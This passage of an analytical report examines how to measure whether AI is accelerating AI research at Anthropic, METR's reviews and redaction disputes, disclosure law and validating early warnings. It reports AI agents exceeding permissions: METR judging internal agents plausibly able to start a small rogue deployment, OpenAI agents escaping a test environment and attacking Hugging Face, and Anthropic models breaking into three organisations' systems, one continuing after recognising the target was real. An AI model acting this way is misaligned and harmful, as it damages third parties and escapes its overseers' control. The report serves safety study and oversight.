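This division compares the present with the past, but people also want to know how much of the pace is due to AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the company as comparing its pace of research with the pace it would have without AI assistance. The two comparisons can give different answers. Suppose scores used to rise by 15 points a year, now rise by 20, and would rise by only 10 without AI because researchers have used up the easy improvements. Progress is then 1.3 times as fast as in the past and twice as fast as it would be without AI. If the company had hired many new researchers,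 the first figure could instead be higher than the second.

### The February report and its staff survey

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Much of its evidence was private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests of AI research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the model.

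In May, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

The small sample and the missing answer can both matter. Suppose, hypothetically, that 15 employees say whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and all 15 say no. If 18% of all staff would say yes, a sample of 15 would still contain no yeses about one time in twenty. If one of the 15 had instead left the question blank but would have said yes, the same reasoning would allow for 28% of staff saying yes.

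METR's larger objection was that Anthropic's reasoning overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. By Amdahl's law, the pace could double while people still did half the work. Evidence that a model cannot replace researchers therefore does not show that Anthropic is below its threshold.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had evaluated Opus 4.6 itself and nobody had publicly reported since the model's release that it could automate a key field. The second reason can't be used for a model that a company hasn't released. METR recommended larger surveys with more detailed answer options, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that could show progress earlier.

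### How to estimate a change of slope

In April, Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the line that Anthropic's earlier models had followed on the AECI. To turn a result like that into an acceleration, an analyst

1. plots the score of each record-setting model against its date,
2. chooses a break, meaning the date at which the pace may have changed,
3. fits one straight line to the scores before the break and another to those after it, and
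4. divides the later slope by the earlier one.

The measured acceleration depends heavily on where the break in the trend is placed. Anthropic tried several breaks, and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares two of them. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, an acceleration of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it went from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, an acceleration of 4.28. The first result is just below Anthropic's threshold, and the second is far above it.

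The earlier slope is nearly the same in both fits, so almost all the difference comes from the later slope. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later slope covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures estimates from Anthropic's graph that the score rose by about 8 points in those two months, which is about 48 points a year, or three times the earlier rate. Even a line drawn directly between the two models therefore gives a different result from Anthropic's fit.

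With so little data after the break, nobody can tell a lasting change of pace from a single jump. Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year, one model jumps 6 points above the line, and later models improve at the old rate. The average pace measured from just before the jump would be 27 points a year after six months and 21 after a year.

| Time since the jump | Points gained | Apparent acceleration |
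|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8.5 | 3.4 |
| 1 year | 21 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 36 | 1.2 |

If the pace had really doubled, the apparent acceleration would be 2 in every row.

Using only record-setting models can also hide a return to the old pace. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, was only about 1 point above the earlier trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it did not count in the slope calculation. Excluding it is reasonable for measuring how capable the best model is, but the estimated acceleration then stays the same until another model sets a record.

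### Faster, but not yet twice as fast

Anthropic had also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate the increase in each researcher's total output. In every model he considered, coding agents alone more than doubled that output.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen even though coding is only part of the job. If research output grew with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code would mean twice as much research. Assuming code matters more than that would give a figure above 2. But if AI-written code used twice as many lines for the same work, eight times as much code would do only four times as much work, and research output would be only about 1.6 times as high.

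Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion, and that Claude has checked the mathematics but no other person has. Doubling what researchers produce may not double the pace of progress, because progress also depends on computing power.

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering February to July. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reader's summary, says that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low" but with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Benzinga reports that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe it had doubled its pace. By its own judgement, Anthropic had therefore not reached the threshold.

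That judgement was hard to check because saturated tests could not help show whether the pace had risen by 1.5 or 2.5 times.

Anthropic's later estimates came closer to 2. In September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In October, the card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. Progress did not necessarily speed up between the two cards, because "at least 1.5" already allowed for 1.7.

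### METR's two reports in November

On 5 November, METR published two reports on Anthropic. For the main one, METR worked inside the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. It had wide access to internal data, though Anthropic kept most of it out of the published version. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included around 15 interviews.

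METR estimated that since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani wrote in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the past year's progress on benchmarks matched that of the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on tasks with clear criteria for success about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

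Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR says its estimate was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because it included unreleased models. A threshold that counts only released models would therefore have given a later warning.

Other choices affected the estimate even more. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysis was done. An estimate of 1.1 means almost nothing has changed, while 2.9 is well past Anthropic's threshold. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis, so it understates the total uncertainty.

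METR also asked what had caused the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but considered this very uncertain and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and rarely made fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that this could soon change.

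The 80% matters if the threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI accounts for 0.72 of the added 0.9, which alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. At that share, total progress would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate before AI's contribution alone doubled it.

In informal Slack polls, staff reported a 12-fold productivity gain, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company. The doubling between polls might still reflect a real increase if staff exaggerated by the same factor both times, but nobody has checked whether they did.

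In its other report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible, because a warning is useful only if it comes before the risk is high. Cotra, as quoted by thezvi, went further and wrote that, on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold.

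If METR is right about July, the public learned of it 16 weeks later. At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic would have made about 31 weeks' worth of past progress in that time. That would have used up nearly all of the 36-week lead time in the earlier example before anyone outside the company was warned.

### Why the baseline matters

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison with them is misleading.

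An error in a score near the break has an especially large effect because it changes both slopes. Suppose a company's best model scores 120 two years before the break, 150 at the break and 180 a year later. The rate goes from 15 to 30 points a year, an acceleration of 2. If the company had tested its model poorly at the break and recorded 146, the rates would be 13 and 34 points a year, and the acceleration would seem to be 2.6, far above the threshold, even though the company's actual progress was the same.

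Small errors in the past rate are also enough to change the verdict. Anthropic's fit with the break at Opus 4.5 gave a later rate of 28.8 points a year. With a past rate of 14.4 points instead of 15.5, the acceleration would have been exactly 2. When Anthropic later fitted a line to its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, the slope was 13.6 points a year, which would make the acceleration 2.1. (The two fits may have used different models or scores, so they are a rough comparison.)

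The choice of years can make an even bigger difference. Epoch AI compared several ways of fitting trends to public data on AI capabilities. On three of its four metrics, separate trend lines fit best for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and for earlier models. Reasoning models showed a one-time jump and improved two to three times as fast. Someone who used the earlier models' pace as "past progress" could have declared a doubling as soon as reasoning models arrived, before AI was doing much of the research at Anthropic.

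METR avoided much of this problem by starting its baseline in March 2024, but it considered that Anthropic's growth in 2023–2025 might have been unusually slow. If so, part of the acceleration is only a return to a normal pace. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's report, METR also thought it might have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen again recently and the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world impact.

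### What public data showed

People who worked from published results had seen much less. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compared Claude Opus 4.6 with METR's time-horizon trend. At a 50% success rate, the model was slightly above the trend line but well within the margin of error. At 80%, it was on the line or slightly below.

The trend Todd used had already become steeper after 2024, so a model could lie exactly on it while AI progress was much faster than in earlier years. His comparison could help show whether the pace had changed again in early 2026, but Opus 4.6 provided hardly any evidence either way. A single model with a wide margin of error would probably have landed near the line even if a speed-up had just begun.

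Naam's complaint that models lag behind on real work inside AI companies also raises doubt about whether benchmarks are a good measure of progress at all. METR's estimate does not refute him, because the AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check. Chan and Huamani report METR's caveat that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and grade. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on benchmarks while the most important research work speeds up much less.

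Epoch AI's results for public models are also mixed. Several curves fitted each metric well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. Its fourth metric, from a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, so whether an index shows acceleration can depend on which tasks it includes.

The unreleased models explain part of the difference between outsiders and METR. As thezvi argues, someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have concluded that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. The unreleased models make that conclusion much harder to defend because they continue the faster pace.

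METR's finding also helps distinguish between rival forecasts. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one. An estimate of 1.9 is much more likely if a forecast of rapid acceleration is right than if Greenblatt's is. But METR's lowest alternative estimate was 1.1, and someone who preferred that analysis would have no reason to abandon Greenblatt's forecast.

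### Acting on an uncertain slope

METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of 2. Waiting for more models would narrow the interval only slowly. Suppose analysts know that the past rate was exactly 15 points a year and that each record-setting model typically falls about 2 points above or below the trend. If a company produces three such models in six months, six in a year and 12 in two years, the 95% intervals would typically be as follows.

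| True acceleration | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1.5 to 2.9 | 1.9 to 2.5 | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 2.5 | 1.8 to 3.2 | 2.2 to 2.8 | 2.4 to 2.6 |

Someone who acts only when the whole interval is above 2 would have to wait six months to a year if the true acceleration were 2.5, and more than a year if it were 2.2. In two years at 2.2 times the old pace, the company would make as much progress as it would have made in 4.4 years at the old pace. Real estimates are less certain than those in the table because nobody knows the past rate exactly. METR's interval, from about a year of data, is almost as wide as the table's six-month intervals.

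The opposite rule would be to act as soon as nobody can rule out an acceleration of 2, which is close to how OpenAI made its precautionary ratings in biology and cybersecurity. Under this rule, Anthropic would probably have raised the alarm in April, when one of its fits gave 4.28. The alarm might have been false, since the evidence then came mostly from one model.

A company could estimate the probability that it has crossed the threshold. If METR's interval is treated as a rough probability distribution with its middle at 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that the true acceleration is at least 2. A precaution is then justified if it would prevent a loss at least 2.5 times its cost. If only AI's contribution counts and METR's 80% figure is correct, the chance falls to about 20%, and the loss would have to be at least five times the cost. The decision therefore depends more on the cost of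 the precaution than on whether the best estimate is 1.9 or 2.1.

A higher threshold would make it easier to tell whether it had been met, but it would give a later warning. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement amounts to five times the pace of 2024, sustained for several months. METR's whole interval for Anthropic is far below a fivefold acceleration, so Anthropic would not have met a similar threshold in October. Requiring the pace to last several months would also prevent one exceptional model from triggering it. But progress would have become two, three and four times as fast before the company reached the threshold, with less time to respond at each stage.

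A company could instead prepare at a lower value and act at a higher one, as Google DeepMind does with its alert thresholds. If Anthropic had set its preparation level at 1.5, its own September estimate would have reached that level about six weeks before METR's reports. Six weeks is too short for most new safeguards, but it could be enough to arrange an outside review or write down what the company would do at 2.

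Anthropic could also remove some of the choices that change the result. It could decide in advance which models count, including unreleased ones, and which years make up the baseline. It could then always compare the latest 12 months with that baseline instead of choosing a break, but this would detect changes in pace more slowly. If the pace doubled three months ago, the 12-month average would show only a 1.25-fold acceleration, and the full doubling would take another nine months to appear.

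Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded on the day METR published its reports. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised a report within weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. To settle whether it has crossed its threshold, Anthropic would have to state in that report what counts as past progress and how much confidence it requires before declaring a crossing.

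## What outsiders can see, and how late

With a clear definition of acceleration, Anthropic would know sooner that it had crossed its threshold. People outside the company would still learn of this only when Anthropic, or someone it had given access, told them, and that delay would reduce the usable margin.

In the 36-week example, the count started when testing began. For a model that a company has not released, it should start when training ends. Suppose staff begin using the model two weeks after that, and outsiders first test it six weeks later. Adding these eight weeks to the 30 for testing, reporting, deciding and building safeguards gives 38 weeks, so the margin falls from 6 weeks to minus 2.

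How much the extra wait matters depends on the threat. A novice cannot get help with a pathogen from a model that only employees can use, so unless someone steals the weights, internal use gives the company extra time to prepare safeguards. But if the threat is that AI speeds up AI research, or that agents escape control inside the company, the danger can begin on the first day of internal use.

### Two cases with dates

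Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. In November, METR disclosed three more internal models, which Anthropic had given it under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

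| Stage | Claude Mythos Preview | Models 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training ended | Before late February 2026 | July, August–September and September–October 2026 |
| Staff were using it | By late February | By late October at the latest |
| An outsider examined it | March, when METR tested an early version | 12 August to 29 October, when METR studied records |
| The public learned of it | Early April, from Anthropic | 5 November, from METR |
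| Anthropic's next formal assessment | Risk Report of 14 August | Promised on 5 November, "in the coming weeks" |

METR added Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart on 8 May, between five and ten weeks after testing it. Outsiders had waited at least ten weeks from the start of internal use for an independent measurement, which showed only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours. METR's *Featured Research* list gives the same date for its review of Anthropic's February argument about the risks of Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic's staff had been using a stronger model since February.

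For the other three models, The Indian Express gives only the months in which training ended, so the delays are ranges. When METR published its report on all three, Model 2 had existed for 14 to 18 weeks, Model 3 for 5 to 14 weeks and Model 4 for 1 to 9 weeks. Readers of the report could not test any of them.

The last delay, from publication to response, is the hardest to measure because people respond in stages. Anthropic published estimates of its acceleration when it announced Mythos Preview, and released its next Risk Report about four months later.

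### A change of pace reported 13 months later

METR dated the change in Anthropic's pace of progress to October 2025 and reported it in November 2026. Part of that delay was unavoidable, because nobody can measure a new pace until several models have been released after the change. Under the assumptions of the earlier table of intervals, six months of data would be enough to show that progress had sped up, though not by exactly how much. That would have been around April 2026, which leaves about seven months of the delay unexplained.

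Anthropic's public Risk Report of 14 August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this report with the private version that Anthropic gave METR. In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it seemed plausible that its overall speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

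The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. Suppose an official who read only the public version put the chance that Anthropic had crossed the threshold at 10%, and one who read the private version put it at 40%. The first would take a precaution only if it would prevent a loss at least ten times its cost, while the second would need a loss only 2.5 times its cost. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to ETV Bharat. If Anthropic had published the private estimate in August, outsiders would have had it 12 weeks sooner.

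The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, concluded that the acceleration is visible only when one counts internal models as well as public ones.

Outsiders also looked for signs of acceleration in company revenue, which can mislead in a different way. In spring 2026, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so growth in the total would speed up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company grew faster.

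Suppose one company earns $90 million and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $10 million and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd therefore asked whether Anthropic could keep up its growth rate once it earned most of the revenue, which would be a real acceleration for the industry. Finding out takes time, and revenue already lags behind capability.

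### Who measures and who decides what to publish

Outsiders who test released models can publish anything, but they have to wait for the release. To learn about internal models sooner, outsiders need a company's cooperation, and the company can ask for something in return. In 2026, METR tested internal models at four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, studied Anthropic's records for 11 weeks, and in October placed staff inside Anthropic, as described in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

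| Source | Internal models | Who measures | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company statement | If the company chooses | The company | The company |
| Outside test of a released model | No | The outsider | The outsider |
| Frontier Risk Report | Yes, by testing them | METR | METR, but companies could withhold their own non-public information |
| METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic | Yes, through records and interviews | Anthropic collected the data and METR analysed them | METR for its conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
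| METR staff inside Anthropic | Yes | METR, with access like an employee's | METR, except for limited categories of information |

For the Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a *rogue deployment*, meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

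The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, and METR published it on 19 May, about nine weeks later. METR expected the agents' ability to sustain a rogue deployment to increase substantially within months, so the finding was already becoming outdated. METR designed the assessment to be repeated at intervals, regardless of when companies release models, and tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

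A company can also be late to learn what its own agents are doing. On 11–13 July that year, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR published its investigation on 26 August. Capability measurements would not have closed this gap, because the missing information was about what the agents had done.

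None of the four companies could veto the Frontier Risk Report. METR considered this an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But a company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. METR disclosed redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. To preserve its relationships with the companies, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

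Letting companies withdraw quietly could make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose one company in five has a serious problem, half of those withdraw once an evaluator finds it, and every other company stays. Only one in nine of the companies left in the report would have a serious problem. Readers could correct for this if they knew how many companies had withdrawn, so publishing that number would help even if the companies stayed anonymous.

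### What METR saw in 11 weeks at Anthropic

For its study of acceleration, METR received benchmark scores for released and unreleased models and data on how efficiently Anthropic trained them. It also saw figures for training compute, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents, along with internal documents about work that AI had done on its own. The agreed scope of its interviews excluded especially sensitive topics. METR thinks the two employees it worked with most closely knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring this acceleration.

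METR had to rely on Anthropic's measurements of the unreleased models because it neither requested nor received access to run them, as Brinsa explains. It could reanalyse the scores but could not run its own tests to check, for example, whether a model had cheated. Anthropic also refused a few requests for data it considered too sensitive.

METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

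The public has to take METR's finding about bottlenecks largely on trust because, as thezvi notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR saw no evidence that limits on data, compute or improvements in training methods would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months. If that is right, AI could speed up research further. But METR was not confident in the finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, so the data Anthropic withheld might have changed its view again.

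Anthropic had stronger formal powers over a smaller METR review but used them less. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but redacted nothing. A review based on one document probably contains little that would help a competitor, and companies that share more may also have more to remove, so a lack of redactions is weak evidence that a company is open.

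### The argument over the redactions

Anthropic described its redactions as removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. (Anthropic was also planning to sell shares to the public that month.)

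METR did not endorse this reasoning. It wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", given what is at stake. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own team disagreed about what it meant, so a reader who could see it might side with the minority.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, argues that an independent evaluator's verdict may not be enough. The paper argues that there are no settled standards for auditing AI companies, though people talk as if there were. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no agreed method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught a model to do well on them. Cotra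 also argues that researchers need to see the evidence to develop better methods, because they cannot learn much from a verdict.

McCandlish and Cotra both worry about running out of time, so their arguments can be compared by their effect on the usable margin. If publishing the evidence let rivals progress 10% faster, a lead time of 36 weeks would shrink to about 33. Secrecy would then lose more time than it saves if officials who cannot check a finding take more than three extra weeks to decide what to do. Anthropic's case for secrecy is strongest for details of its training methods, which could help rivals a lot and would do little to speed up an official's decision. It is much weaker for an estimate of how fast the company is progressing.

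Anthropic could also give the full report to a second evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. Rivals would learn little, and if that evaluator reached the same conclusions, the public would have more reason to trust them. thezvi would go further and have the United States Congress demand the full report.

### Evaluators with desks inside the company

On 15 October, while METR was still finishing its study, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have offices, company computers and access to internal tools. Their access is roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. McCandlish describes the arrangement as separate from the 11-week study.

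The six METR researchers with employee-level access can publish without approval. Anthropic can request redactions only in limited categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can describe any redaction in general terms and say whether it thinks the redaction was justified. Outside evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels need permission to publish.

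If Anthropic interprets "model architecture" narrowly, METR's embedded staff could publish much of the kind of evidence that the company removed in November. If Anthropic takes the phrase to cover anything that explains why training has become more efficient, the new terms would change little for studies of acceleration.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, doubts that six independent researchers are enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he contrasts them with the large teams of examiners that supervise big banks. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and wants their number to grow as the models become more capable.

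The objection is stronger for rare problems than for common ones. If each of the six evaluators read 100 randomly chosen transcripts a week, they would cover 0.6% of the roughly 100,000 that Anthropic's automated systems flag. They would expect to find six examples of a problem that appeared in 1% of the transcripts, which is enough for a rough estimate. If a problem appeared in one transcript in 10,000, they would have about a 6% chance of seeing it in a given week.

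Embedded staff can shorten the delay between internal use and testing because they can examine a model when employees first get it. They can also ask about things nobody thought to include in a data request. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR to publish evidence on past incidents and whether training hides worse behaviour, on whether agents could do serious harm undetected, and on how much AI is accelerating research.

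### What companies have to disclose

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers risks from internal use but requires little public disclosure about particular internal models. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send summaries of any assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests. A developer must publish a report on a specific new model only when it makes the model available to outsiders, so under that rule Anthropic could have kept Models 2, 3 and 4 unannounced.

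Maheshwari and colleagues also cite New York's RAISE Act as a notable legal framework. According to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026), developers must register from November 2026 and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties therefore did not apply when METR published its findings.

Pledges fill some of the gap. Anthropic's policy commits it to Risk Reports with external review, and OpenAI has promised to admit embedded evaluators on similar terms. In September, both companies joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a White House accord on independent evaluations. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that found an evaluation embarrassing could legally stop cooperating.

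A rule could instead start the clock when most employees gain access to a model, the date METR used to place unreleased models on its timeline. If the company in the example at the start of this section gave evaluators access on that day, there would be no six-week wait before testing, and the margin would rise from minus 2 weeks to 4 weeks. Evaluators could notify officials privately at first to protect an unannounced product. Companies might respond by limiting a strong model to a small research team, so the rule would also need to cover any model that does a substantial amount of AI research, however few people use it.

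## How to validate a warning for an event that has never happened

Banking supervisors can count how often an indicator rose before a real crisis. Nobody can do this for a catastrophe caused by AI, because there has never been one, so an indicator's sensitivity (the share of catastrophes it correctly warns of) can't be calculated. Even if a company gives evaluators access to a model on the first day of internal use, it may still not know whether their test is a good indicator.

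False alarms are hard to count even though no catastrophe has happened yet, because an alarm that seems false may only be early. An alarm raised in 2025 about an event that arrives in 2028 would look false throughout 2026 and 2027. A single catastrophe would also be weak evidence of an indicator's sensitivity, since an indicator that fires before only 5% of catastrophes could happen to fire before that one.

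When an event has never happened, people who want to validate an indicator for it have to rely on weaker evidence. They can check the indicator against a milder event that has happened, compare it with other measures, score forecasts that use it, or study near misses.

### A simulated attack and the real ones

A milder event is a useful check on a warning if it involves some of the same steps as the catastrophe. In biology, laboratory trials with harmless stand-ins can provide this check. A closer check is possible in cybersecurity, because AI agents broke into real organisations' systems in 2026 and testers had measured a related skill that spring.

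The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

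The real intrusions became public that summer.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | AISI reports the first complete simulated attack; the earliest of Anthropic's intrusions takes place |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
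| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' role |
| 24 July | Anthropic finds that its models broke into three organisations' systems |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses those intrusions |

The simulated attack gave little or no warning of Anthropic's cases, since the earliest intrusion took place in the same month. The intrusions also required less skill than the simulated attack. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the models used basic techniques and thought, at least at first, that the real systems were part of an exercise. AISI's easier tests were probably a better guide to these intrusions than the 32-step attack.

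In the Hugging Face case, the simulated attack gave at most 13 weeks' notice of the real one. If officials had started work the day AISI published, and had needed 8 weeks to decide and 16 to build safeguards, they would have finished about 11 weeks after the real attack began.

The test also covered a narrower case than the actual intrusion. AISI had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems under those conditions, but could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones, because the simulation had no active defenders. OpenAI's agents first had to get out of a closed test environment, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) cites later AISI results for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and concludes from the intrusion that such "theoretical capabilities"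 carry over to real systems. That is a fair conclusion about skill, but the test could not show whether a model would attack a target without permission, or stop on finding that the target was real. In Anthropic's cases, Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that it had reached a real system, while a newer research model stopped.

Criminals and governments had apparently not yet run attacks with no human involvement. SiliconANGLE reports that Google's threat analysts had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets, although they had confirmed that criminals used AI to build a working attack on a previously unknown flaw. As a warning of fully autonomous attacks, AISI's result could be a false alarm or an early one. It could also be a true alarm that nobody has recognised, because incident reports rarely allow anyone to attribute a change in attacks to AI with confidence,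 as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

The earliest of the three Anthropic intrusions went unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. The company found all three only by reviewing 141,006 test runs, six of which (about one in 23,500) were involved. It had been able to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected anything. In June 2026, someone checking AISI's result against known intrusions by AI agents might have called it a false alarm, although real intrusions had already happened. Someone has to search for the predicted event before a warning can be counted as a false alarm.

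Even with a thorough search, a few cases are weak evidence. Suppose testers follow 12 models, 4 of which pass a simulated attack. Three of those 4 later break into real systems, as does 1 of the 8 that failed. The test's sensitivity is 3/4 and its false-alarm rate is 1/8, so its likelihood ratio is 6. But a worthless test would do at least this well by chance about 7% of the time. The comparison is also fair only if the models had similar opportunities to break in. A weak model in a badly sealed test environment may reach a real system while a stronger one in a well-sealed environment does not.

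### Measures that should move together

If two indicators measure the same underlying ability, they should rise together. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares results from its own cyber tasks with results from METR's software tasks. In February 2026, AISI estimated from its tasks that the time horizon at an 80% success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's tasks gave 4.2 months over a similar period. A separate cyber study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, with ten professional security experts found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 at a 50% success rate, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

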